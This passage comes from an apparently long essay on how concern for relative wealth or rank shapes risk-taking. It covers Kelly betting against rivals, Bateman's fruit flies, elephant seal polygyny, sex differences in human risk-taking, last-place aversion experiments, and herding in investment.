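Lo and colleagues prove similar results for several rounds if both investors keep their stakes fixed. The rule that richer and poorer investors should deviate in different directions is only guaranteed to hold when the rival's stake is close to the Kelly stake. Over an unlimited number of rounds, an investor's share tends to 1 if their wealth grows faster than the rival's, however small the difference. If the rival stakes 30% on the coin, any fixed stake between about 10% and 30% gives faster growth. An investor who cares only about the eventual share therefore has no reason to prefer the Kelly stake to any other in that range.

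Investors in real markets also affect prices. In *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2020) model any number of investors whose purchases determine asset prices. One strategy ensures that the expected logarithm of an investor's share of total wealth never falls, whatever the others do. If everyone uses it, nobody can raise their expected share by switching. In the version without cash, an investor using this strategy divides their wealth among the assets in proportion to each one's expected share of total payoffs. The assets last for only one period, so they resemble short projects more than stocks. Still, the result shows that the link between growth and relative success doesn't depend on fixed odds or on having only one rival.

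### Lineages that can die out

A lineage faces a similar problem when the environment changes unpredictably. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) models a lineage that divides its members between two forms, each suited to a different environment, like the white and dark animals described earlier. In one example, the first environment occurs 59.4% of the time. The first form leaves 3 offspring in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while the second form leaves 0.2 in the first and 1.8 in the second.

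A lineage made up entirely of the first form has the highest average number of offspring, 1.82 per member, but typically shrinks by about a quarter each generation. In the Kelly solution, 60% of the members are the first form, which lowers the average to 1.43 but gives typical growth of about 32% per generation.

Tal and Tran argue that long-run growth is an incomplete measure of success, because lineages compete over limited periods and may die out before the long run arrives. In their model, two lineages compete to be larger after a fixed number of generations. Their initial sizes are random, which serves the same purpose as Bell and Cover's starting gamble. If extinction is not a threat, the Kelly mix is the only symmetric equilibrium for any number of generations. It is also the equilibrium if the winner is the first lineage to reach a given size.

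The simulations give the same result when a lineage dies out only at a very small size. If the extinction threshold is higher, the equilibrium can move away from the Kelly mix or disappear, and there can be several equilibria, including some in which the two lineages use different mixes. It makes sense that the threshold matters, because a lineage that takes the Kelly gamble can shrink a lot before it recovers. A mutant facing a lineage that doesn't use the Kelly mix may also do better with some other mix, so the existence of the equilibrium doesn't show that evolution would reach it.

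The Kelly rule already accounts for the penalty described earlier for luck that a whole type shares, but not for Gillespie's penalty for independent luck or the danger of extinction.

### One rival or many

Bell and Cover's argument also works for more than two players if they can make any fair gamble before investing. Suppose ten players compete to finish first, and nine of them make the ten-player gamble from the previous section and then invest by the Kelly rule. The tenth player's probability of winning is at most a tenth of the average ratio of that player's wealth to the Kelly portfolio's. This average can't be more than 1, so the probability can't be more than 10%. The portfolio is therefore the same as with two players, and only the starting gamble is more extreme.

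Players who can't buy such gambles have to get their risk from their investments, so the number of rivals affects how they should invest. Suppose each player bets for ten rounds on their own coin, which wins 60% of the time, and all but one stake 20% of their wealth each round. The table compares three stakes for the remaining player, with ties settled at random.

| Stake | Typical growth per round | Expected share against one rival | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of finishing first among ten |
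|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 49% | 44% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | −3.3% | 42% | 39% | 21% |

Of these three stakes, the Kelly stake is best for growth, for expected share and for beating one rival. But a stake of 50% gives twice the chance of finishing first among ten. A player who stakes that much and wins six of the ten bets loses 29% of their wealth, but eight wins are enough to beat any rival, even one who wins all ten.

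The advantage depends on the contest ending soon. After 100 rounds, the player who stakes 50% has only about a 6% chance of being first, because the slow growth of their typical wealth outweighs the greater chance of an extreme result. A player who wants to finish first among many therefore has reason to bet much more than the Kelly stake in a short contest, but not in a long one.

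## Reproductive inequality and sex differences in risk-taking

In many species a few males father most of the young. Dekel and Scotchmer suggested that their result on winner-take-all contests might therefore help explain why men seem to take more risks than women. For this explanation to work, males' reproductive success must vary more than females' and depend on rank among rivals rather than luck. Risky acts must improve a male's chance of high rank. The tendency to take such risks must also be heritable, and humans must have kept it.

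Unequal reproduction alone doesn't make risk-taking beneficial. Suppose ten females have one offspring each, and one male fathers all ten. If he fathered them because he happened to be nearby, gambling doesn't help. If he fathered them because he found the most food, gambling can help, as it does in the ten-person contest described at the beginning. Male success varies equally in both cases, so we can't tell from the variance alone whether gambling helps.

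### Bateman's fruit flies

The classic evidence that males vary more comes from an experiment that Angus Bateman published in 1948. Bateman put three or five flies of each sex in a bottle and let them mate for a few days. Each fly carried one copy of its own conspicuous mutation, which it would pass to half its offspring. Bateman could identify both parents of any offspring with two mutations, and he used these offspring to count each fly's mates.

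Bateman concluded that males varied more than females in their numbers of mates and offspring, and that extra mates increased a male's offspring more than a female's. Biologists call the slope of offspring number on mate number the Bateman gradient. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) reports that Bateman expected males to compete more than females in humans as in flies, because a sperm takes fewer resources to produce than an egg.

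The method requires that the mutations not affect survival, in which case a quarter of the offspring should inherit a mutation from each parent. Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, found only 15% among 8,093 offspring, so many of these flies must have died before being counted. The method also identified fathers for 45% of the offspring but mothers for only 41%, although every fly has both. Forty-three males seemed to have had no mates, yet 15 of them had a total of 245 offspring.

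Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty (2020), in *Bateman's Data*, reanalysed Bateman's notebooks, which cover 65 bottles. In 27 of them, the proportions of offspring were wrong. Of the other 38, 34 showed no sex difference in the variance of offspring and 37 showed none in the variance of mates. However, a single bottle provides little information. With three flies of each sex, a standard two-sided test detects a difference only if one variance is at least about 39 times the other. With five of each, the ratio must be almost 10. The reanalysis shows that Bateman's data don't support his conclusion, but it is only weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

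A better experiment has since supported Bateman. In *Evidence for stronger sexual selection in males than in females*, Davies, Janicke and Morrow (2023) used an eye-color marker that avoids the survival problem, and watched the flies mate. Males varied more in both mates and offspring and had a steeper Bateman gradient, but few females mated again, so the experiment gives limited evidence about whether females benefit from doing so. Comparing many species, *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom* (Janicke, Häderer and colleagues, 2016) found stronger sexual selection on males, and *Stronger net selection on males across animals* (Winkler, Moiron and colleagues, 2021) found the same for selection as a whole. *Is more always better when it comes to mating?* (Kokko and Jennions, 2023) explains that females also tend to have more offspring when they have more mates, so the difference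 between the sexes is one of degree.

### Elephant seals

Elephant seals are the standard example of extreme reproductive inequality. Adult male southern elephant seals weigh nearly five times as much as females, and a successful male controls a harem of up to 100. In *Extreme polygyny results in intersex differences in age-dependent survival*, Volzke, Cleeland and colleagues (2023) estimate that about 4% of adult males have harems. Dekel and Scotchmer cite a sample in which only 8.8% of males ever bred.

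Male reproductive success can depend on social rank. Le Boeuf (1974), in *Male-male Competition and Reproductive Success in Elephant Seals*, followed northern elephant seals for six seasons and found that how often a male copulated was directly related to his rank. Some primates show a similar pattern. *Female fertile phase synchrony, and male mating and reproductive skew* reports that the top-ranking males in a study of crested macaques fathered 12 of 14 infants.

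A single season exaggerates the inequality among males, because a male's success changes with age. Male northern elephant seals have the most offspring at about age 10 or 11, according to *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, so many of those without a harem are too young or too old. Females also differ in how many pups they produce. UC Santa Cruz (2019) reports a study of 7,735 females in which a small number of long-lived mothers produced most of the pups. According to *Offspring sex ratio increases with male reproductive success*, the variance in lifetime reproductive success is about four times as large for males as for females, which is a big difference but smaller than the harems suggest.

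Observed behavior can be even more misleading in other species. Male California sea lions hold territories, and observers had seen a few males account for most of the copulations. But *Weak Polygyny in California Sea Lions* used paternity tests at two islands over several seasons and found that only one male had fathered more than two pups.

Elephant seals also provide evidence that taking risks can help males gain rank. A male needs to be very large to win a harem, and males feed in places where they can grow fast. *Trade-offs between foraging reward and mortality risk drive sex-specific foraging strategies* (Kienle, Friedlaender and colleagues, 2022) compared male northern elephant seals, which feed near the seabed on the continental shelf, with females, which hunt in the open ocean. The males gained six times as much mass and acquired energy 4.1 times as fast, but had a higher risk of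 death. Some of the difference in mass gain reflects the males' larger size. Male and female southern elephant seals divide their feeding grounds in much the same way.

Volzke and colleagues estimated survival from records of 14,008 southern elephant seals. Annual male survival falls from about 74% at age 8 to about 50% at age 10, while female survival stays near 80%. At the age-10 rates, a quarter of males would survive another two years, compared with almost two-thirds of females. Dangerous feeding grounds may be one reason for the males' lower survival, but growing, fasting and fighting also use a lot of energy, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

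A male that feeds on the shelf risks his life but gets more food on average, so he isn't taking a fair gamble. A small male that stays safe will probably never breed, so he has few future offspring to lose. A female breeds almost every year from an early age, so she loses many more future offspring if she dies early.

### How unequal men are

Even in human societies where polygyny is common, the sexes differ much less in reproductive inequality than they do in other polygynous mammals. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, by Ross and colleagues, compares records of 80,223 people with data on 49 other mammals. It measures reproductive skew, which is how unequally offspring are distributed within each sex. The index is zero when the inequality is what chance would produce if everyone had the same prospects. In human societies where polygyny is common, the gap between male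 and female skew was 0.80 smaller than in polygynous mammals on the study's square-root scale (89% interval 0.53 to 1.03). That gap differed by only 0.13 between these societies and those that impose monogamy.

Men's reproductive success was slightly more unequal than women's under every marriage system. Brown and colleagues compared 18 populations and found that the ratio of male to female variance ranged from 0.79 to 4.75. The ratio was clearly above 1 in polygynous societies but not in monogamous ones. The highest value, for the Dogon of Mali, is similar to the figure for elephant seals.

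One reason for the small human gap is that most men in polygynous societies have only one wife. Ross and colleagues report that among foragers, an average of 14% of married men have more than one. Another reason is that children depend heavily on food, land and time from their fathers, and a man with two wives must divide these between two families. The distant past may have been somewhat different, since sex differences in body size and evidence from the Y chromosome suggest a history of mild to moderate polygyny.

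*A matter of time* (Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues, 2023) counted the partners and children of 219,086 people in Finland up to the age of 46. People with more partners tended to have more children. The link was stronger for men, but it came mainly from the difference between having a partner and never having one. Among the roughly 92% who had lived with a partner, those with more partners had fewer children, except for men in the poorest quarter.

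Finnish men therefore seem to gain mainly from finding one partner rather than from having several. As with Rubin and Paul's threshold, only men who would otherwise stay single have much reason to take risks. Together with the weak link between men's status and their number of children, this suggests that competition for mates would favor risk-taking in some men at some ages, but much less strongly than in elephant seals.

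### Young men and homicide

Wilson and Daly (1985), in *Competitiveness, Risk Taking, and Violence*, argued that this can be seen in homicide. They studied killings in Detroit in 1972 and found that offenders and victims were very similar, with young men predominating in both groups and unemployed and unmarried men greatly overrepresented. Many of the killings, perhaps most, grew out of competition for status. They called the pattern the young male syndrome and saw gambling and daredevil stunts as other signs of the same taste for risk.

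Hopkins formalizes this argument using the model of unequal rewards described earlier, in which everyone is risk-averse once the contest for rank is over. If men face more unequal rewards than women, the people who gamble should be mostly young, low-ranked men. Hopkins points out that the ordinary economic view instead predicts that young people take fewer risks, because they have less wealth and should be more careful with it.

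The Detroit figures fit this account, but they also fit others. Unmarried men spend more time in bars and on the street, and violent men may find it harder to marry or keep a job. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same men as they gained or lost jobs and partners, or study changes in men's prospects that their temperament did not cause.

### A small average difference

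The sex difference is much smaller for most risky choices than for homicide. In the best-known meta-analysis, *Gender Differences in Risk Taking* (1999), Byrnes, Miller and Schafer combined 150 studies and found that men took more risks by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen man would take more risks than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time. The gap was larger for physical skills and intellectual risks, and close to zero for smoking. It differed between age groups and was smaller in more recent studies.

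Measured sex differences in risk-taking depend on the task, even when all the risks involve money. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, collected 54 studies that used the same list of choices between two lotteries. Fewer than one in ten found a significant sex difference, and the difference in the combined data was very small. Larger gaps tend to appear in tasks that offer a riskless option, so part of an apparent general liking for risk may be a response to certainty.

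In the survey of 76 countries that Pickard and colleagues used, men were about 0.17 standard deviations more willing to take risks than women. Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, found that sex differences in preferences were larger in richer countries and where women had more equal opportunities. Mata, Josef and Hertwig (2016), in *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe*, found that people in most of 77 countries became less willing to take risks as they aged, but the decline was less steep where life was harder.

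A small sex difference in average risk-taking can produce a larger difference at the extremes, but not one large enough to explain why men commit roughly nine in ten homicides worldwide. If willingness to take risks follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, and men's average is 0.17 standard deviations higher, men would outnumber women by less than two to one among people more than three standard deviations above the women's average. Either men vary more than women, or lethal violence depends on something more specific than willingness to take risks, such as a readiness to fight other men.

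### What inheritance can show

Twin studies suggest that attitudes to risk are partly heritable. *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini et al., 2009) compared identical and fraternal twins in Sweden and attributed about 20% of the variation in risk-taking to genes, which is enough for selection to act on.

But it doesn't explain the difference between the sexes. Genes could account for much of the variation within each sex while upbringing caused the whole gap between them. Men and women also share nearly all their genes, so if bold fathers had more children, their daughters would tend to become bolder too. The sexes would diverge only if the relevant genes had different effects in each, perhaps through hormones. Dekel and Scotchmer cite research on mammals in which male sex hormones strongly affect behavior, and a study linking compulsive gambling to unusual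 brain chemistry. Neither finding shows that ancestral contests produced the trait. They also cite an experiment in which rats choosing between lotteries were risk-averse.

### Willingness to compete

Economists have studied competitiveness separately from risk. In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition? Do Men Compete Too Much?* (Niederle and Vesterlund, 2007), students added sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes. They could earn 50 cents per correct answer or enter a tournament that paid $2 per correct answer to the best of four and nothing to the others. The tournament pays more on average for anyone whose chance of winning exceeds one in four. Men and women performed equally well, but 73% of the men and 35% of the women entered the tournament.

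Confidence explained part of the gap. Three-quarters of the men believed they had come first in their group of four in an earlier round, compared with 43% of the women. Niederle and Vesterlund concluded that a gap remained after they controlled for confidence and attitudes to risk, and attributed the remainder to a taste for competition itself.

Many experiments have replicated the basic result, but later work casts doubt on that interpretation. A single question about risk or confidence is a noisy measure, so controlling for the answer removes only part of the trait's influence. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, measured both traits several times in students at Caltech. Once they corrected for the noise, risk and confidence explained the sex gap in tournament entry. Entering a tournament is a gamble, so some of the evidence for male competitiveness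 may instead reflect attitudes to risk.

In *Gender Differences in Competition*, Gneezy, Leonard and List (2009) compared the strongly patriarchal Maasai of Tanzania with the Khasi of northeast India, who pass family property through the female line. Participants threw tennis balls into a bucket and chose between a fixed payment per success and three times as much if they beat an unseen rival.

| Society | Men who chose to compete | Women who chose to compete |
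|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 50% | 26% |
| Khasi | 39% | 54% |

Each society had fewer than a hundred participants, so the reversal among the Khasi could be partly chance. The contrast between the societies is stronger evidence, but they differ in many ways besides inheritance, and comparing two societies can't show which difference matters.

### When men outnumber women

A shortage of women changes men's prospects without directly changing their genes or upbringing. Suppose 115 men compete for 100 wives and the poorest 15 stay single. The wealth cutoff for marrying works like Rubin and Paul's threshold, except that it depends on the number of rivals. Hopkins's extension of the model to marriage predicts more risk-taking as the number of men rises, but only for men at the margin.

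China provides the best-known test, because parents' preference for sons left it with many more young men than women. In *The Competitive Saving Motive* (2011), Wei and Zhang found that families with a son saved more where the surplus of boys was larger. They estimated that competition for wives could account for about half the rise in the household savings rate between 1990 and 2007. Here the competition led to thrift, as in Cole and colleagues' model of marriage.

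Wei and Zhang also found more risk-taking in regions with more surplus men. In *Sex Ratios, Entrepreneurship, and Economic Growth in the People's Republic of China* (2011), they reported that private businesses grew faster in these regions, and that parents with a son there were more willing to accept dangerous or unpleasant work. Parents, including mothers, take many of these risks, so the results are better evidence of the rewards for rank than of an inherited male taste for risk. Regions with a stronger preference for sons may also differ in other ways that affect saving and business.

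Studies of violence are less consistent. *Too Many Men* (Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder 2014) reviews them and finds that some link a surplus of males to more violence and others to less. Even in fruit flies, a surplus of males has less effect than expected. *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* reports experiments in which it made male success more variable but left the Bateman gradient unchanged, and chance in mating could explain the extra variation.

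### Social roles and measurement

*The Origins of Sex Differences in Human Behavior* (Eagly and Wood, 1999) argues that people acquire the traits suited to the work their society gives them. If men do most of the hunting, fighting and trading, boys will learn to take the risks these jobs require. Physical differences such as strength and pregnancy help determine who does what, but this explanation doesn't require men and women to have inherited different preferences.

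Questionnaires may also exaggerate the gap by asking mostly about risks that men take. Morgenroth and colleagues (2018), in *Sex, Drugs, and Reckless Driving*, found that standard questions emphasized activities such as gambling and dangerous sports. When they added risks that women take more often, men no longer scored higher overall. Defenders of the evolutionary account can fairly reply that it predicts a liking only for risks that could win status or mates. But this makes the theory harder to test unless researchers decide in advance which risks those are.

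The two accounts differ most clearly in the following cases.

| Case | If sexual selection matters most | If social roles matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women begin to do similar work | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Men face more rivals for wives, but work roles stay the same | Men likely to stay single take more risks | Little change |
| Children reach puberty | The gap widens in most societies | The gap widens where training for adult roles differs |

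The wider gap in more equal countries counts against a simple version of the role account, though men and women in rich countries still tend to do different jobs. The Chinese results fit the prediction about rivals, but parents who understood the marriage market would behave the same way even without an evolved taste for risk.

Evidence on puberty favors social roles as the explanation for sex differences, at least in competitiveness. *Gender, Competitiveness, and Socialization at a Young Age* (Andersen et al., 2013) compared children aged 7 to 15 among the Khasi and in a nearby patriarchal society. Girls in the patriarchal society became less willing to compete than boys around puberty, while Khasi children showed no gap at any age. Children in both societies go through the same hormonal changes, so hormones alone can't explain the difference. An inherited rule that responds to local rewards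 could still explain it if Khasi girls have more to gain from winning than girls in the patriarchal society.

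## Experiments on last place and rank

Outside the laboratory, people of low rank also tend to differ from others in wealth, temperament and upbringing, so it is hard to tell whether rank itself changes how they gamble. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning ranks at random. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) did so in *Last-Place Aversion* to test whether people have a particular dislike of being last. They suggest that such a dislike might have evolved because, in a monogamous society with about as many men as women, only those at the very bottom would fail to marry, so last place would matter far more than any other.

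### A gamble offered to six ranks

The first experiment had 84 participants in groups of six. In each of nine rounds, a computer randomly gave the six players balances from $1.75 to $3.00, spaced 25 cents apart, and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose between a sure 13 cents and a lottery that won 50 cents with probability 3/4 and lost $1 with probability 1/4. The lottery pays 12.5 cents on average, almost the same as the sure option.

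The table shows how the lottery affects each player's rank if the others' balances stay where they are. Ties count as the lower place.

| Place | Balance | Chance of being last if safe | Chance of being last if gambling | Average places gained by gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 2 | $2.75 | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |
| 3 | $2.50 | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | $2.25 | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
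| 5 | $2.00 | 0% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 6 | $1.75 | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |

Someone who cares only about avoiding last place should gamble in sixth place, where the sure 13 cents isn't enough to catch the fifth player. They should play safe in places two to five, because only a lost gamble could put them last. Someone who values every place equally should be steadily more willing to gamble the lower they rank.

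Players in last place chose the lottery about 70% of the time, compared with about 57% for players in the first five places, who differed little from one another. Ordinary risk aversion would predict the reverse, because people in earlier experiments took more risk when they had more money.

There is only weak evidence that gambling jumps in last place, as last-place aversion predicts, rather than rising gradually as rank falls. When Kuziemko and colleagues allowed for a steady effect of rank, the extra gambling in last place fell from 13 percentage points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). Last-place players may also gamble more because they have no rank to lose. Allowing for the average change in rank left an effect of 11 points, significant only at the 10% level.

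### What the others are expected to do

The table assumes that players ignore each other's choices. If the fifth player expects the last one to gamble, playing safe may leave them in last place, since the last player would pass them by winning. If these two care only about avoiding last place and the top four play safe, then in equilibrium the fifth player gambles 92% of the time and the last player 31%. The players in the experiment clearly didn't behave this way. Most of them probably treated the others' balances as fixed, as people often do in games like this.

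In a second version, 72 players kept their winnings and losses from round to round. The fifth player gambled as much as the last, perhaps because players who face the same neighbor repeatedly start to anticipate that neighbor's choices. In some rounds, the last player couldn't catch the fifth by winning unless the fifth also gambled and lost. Low-ranked players didn't choose the lottery more often than other players in those rounds. This is some of the best evidence that they gambled to escape last place, and not because losing had made them reckless.

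Participants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, or treated it as a game they should try to win. To guard against this, Kuziemko and colleagues seated players behind screens, let them choose their own screen names and paid them privately. The software described the bottom player as sixth, never as last. A general urge to win should also have made the top two players compete for first place, but there was no sign of that.

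### Giving money to the person below

The next experiment involved no risk. Six players had balances from $1 to $6, and each had to give an extra $2, which they could not keep, to the person just above or just below them. The first and last players chose between their two nearest neighbors. For a player in the middle ranks, helping the person below meant being overtaken. The 42 participants gave the money to the lower-ranked person 75% of the time. The rate was over 80% in the top half and under 60% for the player in fifth place, who would become last by doing so.

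A dislike of inequality can explain why most people helped the person below, but not why the fifth player did so less often. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's standard model of that dislike, the choice has the same effect on inequality for each of the first five players. Models in which people want to help the poorest also fail to explain this difference.

A version with 72 players in groups of eight tested whether people simply want to be above the median. The player in fifth place, just below the median, was as generous as those higher up, while the player in seventh place was again the least generous. The player in sixth place was also somewhat less generous, which suggests that people dislike being near the bottom as well as being last.

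Kuziemko and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in politics. They surveyed 489 American workers in 2010, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour, and almost 80% wanted it raised. Support was about 14 percentage points lower among those earning up to a dollar more than the minimum, after controlling for politics and background. A raise could have left these workers tied for the lowest wage. Worries about losing their jobs did not explain the gap. Without controls for background, however, the gap in the full sample was smaller and not statistically significant. The survey provides no evidence about risk-taking.

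### Failed replications

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, including one result from the paper *Last-Place Aversion*. Eleven of the 18 replications succeeded, but this one failed, according to the entry *Last-Place Aversion* in FORRT's database of replications.

Camerer and colleagues picked the result at random from several that seemed equally central, so the failure to replicate it doesn't bear directly on the rest of the paper. They chose sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. A study with a 90% chance of detecting that effect has only about a 37% chance of detecting a true effect half as large. The failure is therefore good evidence that the original estimate was too high, but weaker evidence that there is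 no effect.

Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also failed to find last-place aversion when they repeated the original design. When they kept each player's rank the same across rounds, they found a distinct dislike of last place. People at most ranks also disliked changes that reversed the order of two people. A rank that lasts a minute may matter too little to affect behavior, which would explain why fixed ranks gave a clearer result. But the fixed-rank design is new and needs to be replicated before it can settle the question. Both designs concern how money is divided, so they don't test whether the last player gambles more.

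People at the bottom may also respond to their rank by working harder rather than gambling. In *First-Place Loving and Last-Place Loathing* (2018), David Gill and colleagues told people how they ranked at a task and found that effort rose most among those ranked first or last. But Kuziemko and colleagues cite a study in which students who learned their exam rank worked harder only if the rank was high.

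### Rank without a prize

Tournaments in sport and finance usually give competitors both a rank and a reward for it, so they can't show which of the two makes people gamble. Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) separated them in *Rank matters*. In their experiment, 180 students in Gothenburg played in groups of ten and invested over 12 rounds. Some students were paid according to their final rank, with prizes for the top five. Others were paid according to their own results but saw everyone's holdings. A third set was paid in the same way but saw only their own holdings.

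Every available asset had an expected return of zero. One type, a long shot, gained 75 tokens per share with probability 1/6 and otherwise lost 15. Another gained 15 with probability 5/6 and otherwise lost 75. Both had the same variance, so a student who switched between them changed only the skew of the returns. A third type gained or lost 20 with equal probability.

The table shows how the last player's portfolio differed from the leader's in the first nine rounds, in percentage points of the portfolio.

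| Type of asset | Paid by rank | Rank shown but unpaid | Rank hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shots | +23 | +18 | −6 |
| Likely small gain, unlikely large loss | −17 | −27 | −5 |

Students who were behind favored long shots, and those who were ahead favored the opposite kind of bet, even when they were not paid for rank. Among the students not paid for rank, the gap in long shots between those behind and those ahead grew to about 32 points in the last three rounds.

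Rank was not random. A long shot loses five times out of six, so students who liked long shots would tend to fall behind, and low-ranked students would choose more long shots even if nobody cared about rank. The same pattern should then have appeared in the third group, but the table shows no sign of it. The difference between the second and third groups is 24 points for long shots, with a standard error of about 12, so the evidence that rank alone matters is suggestive but not overwhelming.

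Dijk and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a desire for status. But seeing other people's results also gives students a new standard for judging their own. A student who is 500 tokens up may feel like a winner until they see that most of the others are 1,000 up. If people take more risks when they feel they are losing, as prospect theory holds, students could make the same choices without caring about status itself.

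For each type of asset, students could choose between a version that depended on their own die and one that depended on a die shared by the whole group. Rank made no difference to this choice. This contradicted the prediction that leaders would favor the shared die, for the same reason that a leading sailor copies the boat behind, and that those behind would avoid it. The students saw one another's token holdings but not their purchases, so it may not have occurred to them that they could copy anyone.

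### Students and professionals

Student samples may be a poor guide to how professionals respond to rank. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk whether rank determined their pay or was only displayed. Students who were behind did so only when rank determined their pay. According to *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions*, the rankings were private and anonymous, so the professionals weren't trying to impress anyone. Finance may attract people who care about rank, or professionals may come to care about it after years of published rankings.

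The students in Gothenburg did respond to rank that carried no payment, so the two studies seem to disagree. One possible reason is that Dijk and colleagues found a change in the type of risk people took, which might not show up in a measure of total risk. A later comparison without students would make the question easier to settle, but most experiments still recruit on campus. *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024) found that participants competing for a bonus took more risk when their rank was low, and also whenever it had just fallen, even if they were still near the top.

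Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) found that how much risk people take depends on what their ranking is based on. They point out that many experiments assign ranks at random. This makes it easier to identify cause and effect, but people may care less about a rank that doesn't reflect anything about them.

Another limitation is that the stakes were small. Kuziemko and colleagues paid one player per session for one round of the lottery game, so each choice had little chance of affecting anyone's earnings. Students in Gothenburg earned about €28 on average. Such experiments can show that people care about rank, but not whether anyone would risk their savings for it.

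### Feeling poorer than others

In psychology, relative deprivation is the sense of having less than the people one compares oneself with. Some experiments create this feeling without changing anyone's actual rank. In *Subjective Relative Income and Lottery Ticket Purchases* (2008), Emily Haisley and colleagues asked people at a bus station in Pittsburgh about their income. People given a scale that would put almost everyone in the lowest bracket went on to buy about twice as many lottery tickets as people given an ordinary scale.

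In *Perceived Relative Deprivation and Risk* (2018), Cecilia Mo studied a much more serious gamble, accepting a job far from home that may be genuine or may lead to forced labor. Traffickers in parts of Nepal recruit people with such offers. Mo used a survey experiment to make some respondents feel poorer than others, and found that this made them more willing to take risks. She argues that relative deprivation therefore makes people more vulnerable to trafficking. The setting is far closer to real hardship than a university laboratory, but making a choice in a survey is still very different from leaving home with a stranger.

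The economist Oded Stark offers a formal explanation in *Relative deprivation as a cause of risky behaviors* (2020). Stark measures a person's relative deprivation as the fraction of people who are richer, multiplied by how much richer they are on average. Suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth minus relative deprivation, and a person has wealth of 1 while 90% of the population have 2. Each extra unit of wealth reduces the person's deprivation by 0.9, which adds a constant to the slope of utility without changing its curvature. The person would pay 0.074 to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose 0.5, while someone with the same wealth who is far ahead of everyone else would pay 0.134.

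Relative deprivation makes this person less cautious, but not fond of gambling. Nobody in the example would accept a fair bet of any size, because as a person gets richer, fewer people remain ahead and each extra unit of wealth reduces deprivation by less. This differs from Robson's model, where the chance to overtake a crowd can make a fair bet attractive. Stark and colleagues find in *Pure rank preferences and variation in risk-taking behavior* (2019) that people who care only about rank take more risks the higher they rank.

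The experiments don't yet show whether people at the bottom or in the middle of society have more reason to gamble for rank. Hopkins counts the Gothenburg results against the models in which people in the middle gamble most, but those models' predictions depend on where people are crowded together. When six players have evenly spaced balances, the last one has five people to overtake and nobody to fall behind, so a simple taste for rank also predicts that the last player will gamble. A better test would give most players similar, middling balances and a few players much lower ones, then see who takes the lottery.

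## When relative concerns produce herding

In the Gothenburg experiment, students who were ahead didn't copy their rivals' risks. But outside the laboratory, investors often hold the same assets as their friends and neighbors, and a concern for relative wealth could be one reason. The same concern could lead someone to put their savings into a business that nobody else owns.

### When others' wealth makes money more valuable

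People may copy their neighbors' investments or seek different risks, depending on how the neighbors' wealth changes the value of an extra dollar. Someone who values extra money more when the neighbors are rich will want investments that pay off at those times and so will buy what the neighbors own, while someone who values it less then will look for risks the neighbors don't share. Roussanov (2010), in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, calls these attitudes "keeping up with the Joneses" and "getting ahead of the Joneses", respectively.

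Under all three utility functions in the table, a person is worse off when average wealth *C* rises, but the functions lead to different choices, so envy alone doesn't determine which attitude a person has. Here *c* is the person's own wealth, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1.

| Utility | Value of an extra unit | When others get richer, this value | Best response to others' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
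| ln(*c* − *gC*) | 1/(*c* − *gC*) | Rises | Copy them |
| ln(*c*/*C*) | 1/*c* | Stays the same | Ignore them |
| *c*/*C* | 1/*C* | Falls | Avoid them |

An investor with the middle function simply follows the Kelly rule.

### Copying as the safe choice

With utility ln(*c* − *gC*), falling far behind is ruinous, because utility drops without limit as a person's wealth *c* falls toward *gC*, where *C* is average wealth. Suppose *g* is 0.8, everyone starts with 1, and the neighbors have put everything into an asset that will be worth 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The table shows how far a person ends up above the ruin line, 0.8*C*.

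| Choice | Neighbors end with 1.5 | Neighbors end with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cash | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Put 80% in the neighbors' asset | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copy the neighbors completely | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Cash is the safest choice in absolute terms, but it ruins this person half the time. A separate asset with the same odds as the neighbors' would ruin the person a quarter of the time. Copying the neighbors completely keeps the person's relative wealth constant, so the person is never ruined. But the best choice in this case is to copy 80% of the neighbors' risk.

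With this utility function, people copy a little less than fully, so a herd in a fair asset cannot last by itself. If everyone responded in the same way, the share of wealth in the asset would shrink from 100% to 80%, then 64%, and eventually to nothing. But a herd can last if some people don't adjust. Suppose a fifth of the neighbors hold only their employer's stock, which is a fair bet. The others respond to them and to one another, and end up with 44% of their wealth in the same stock.

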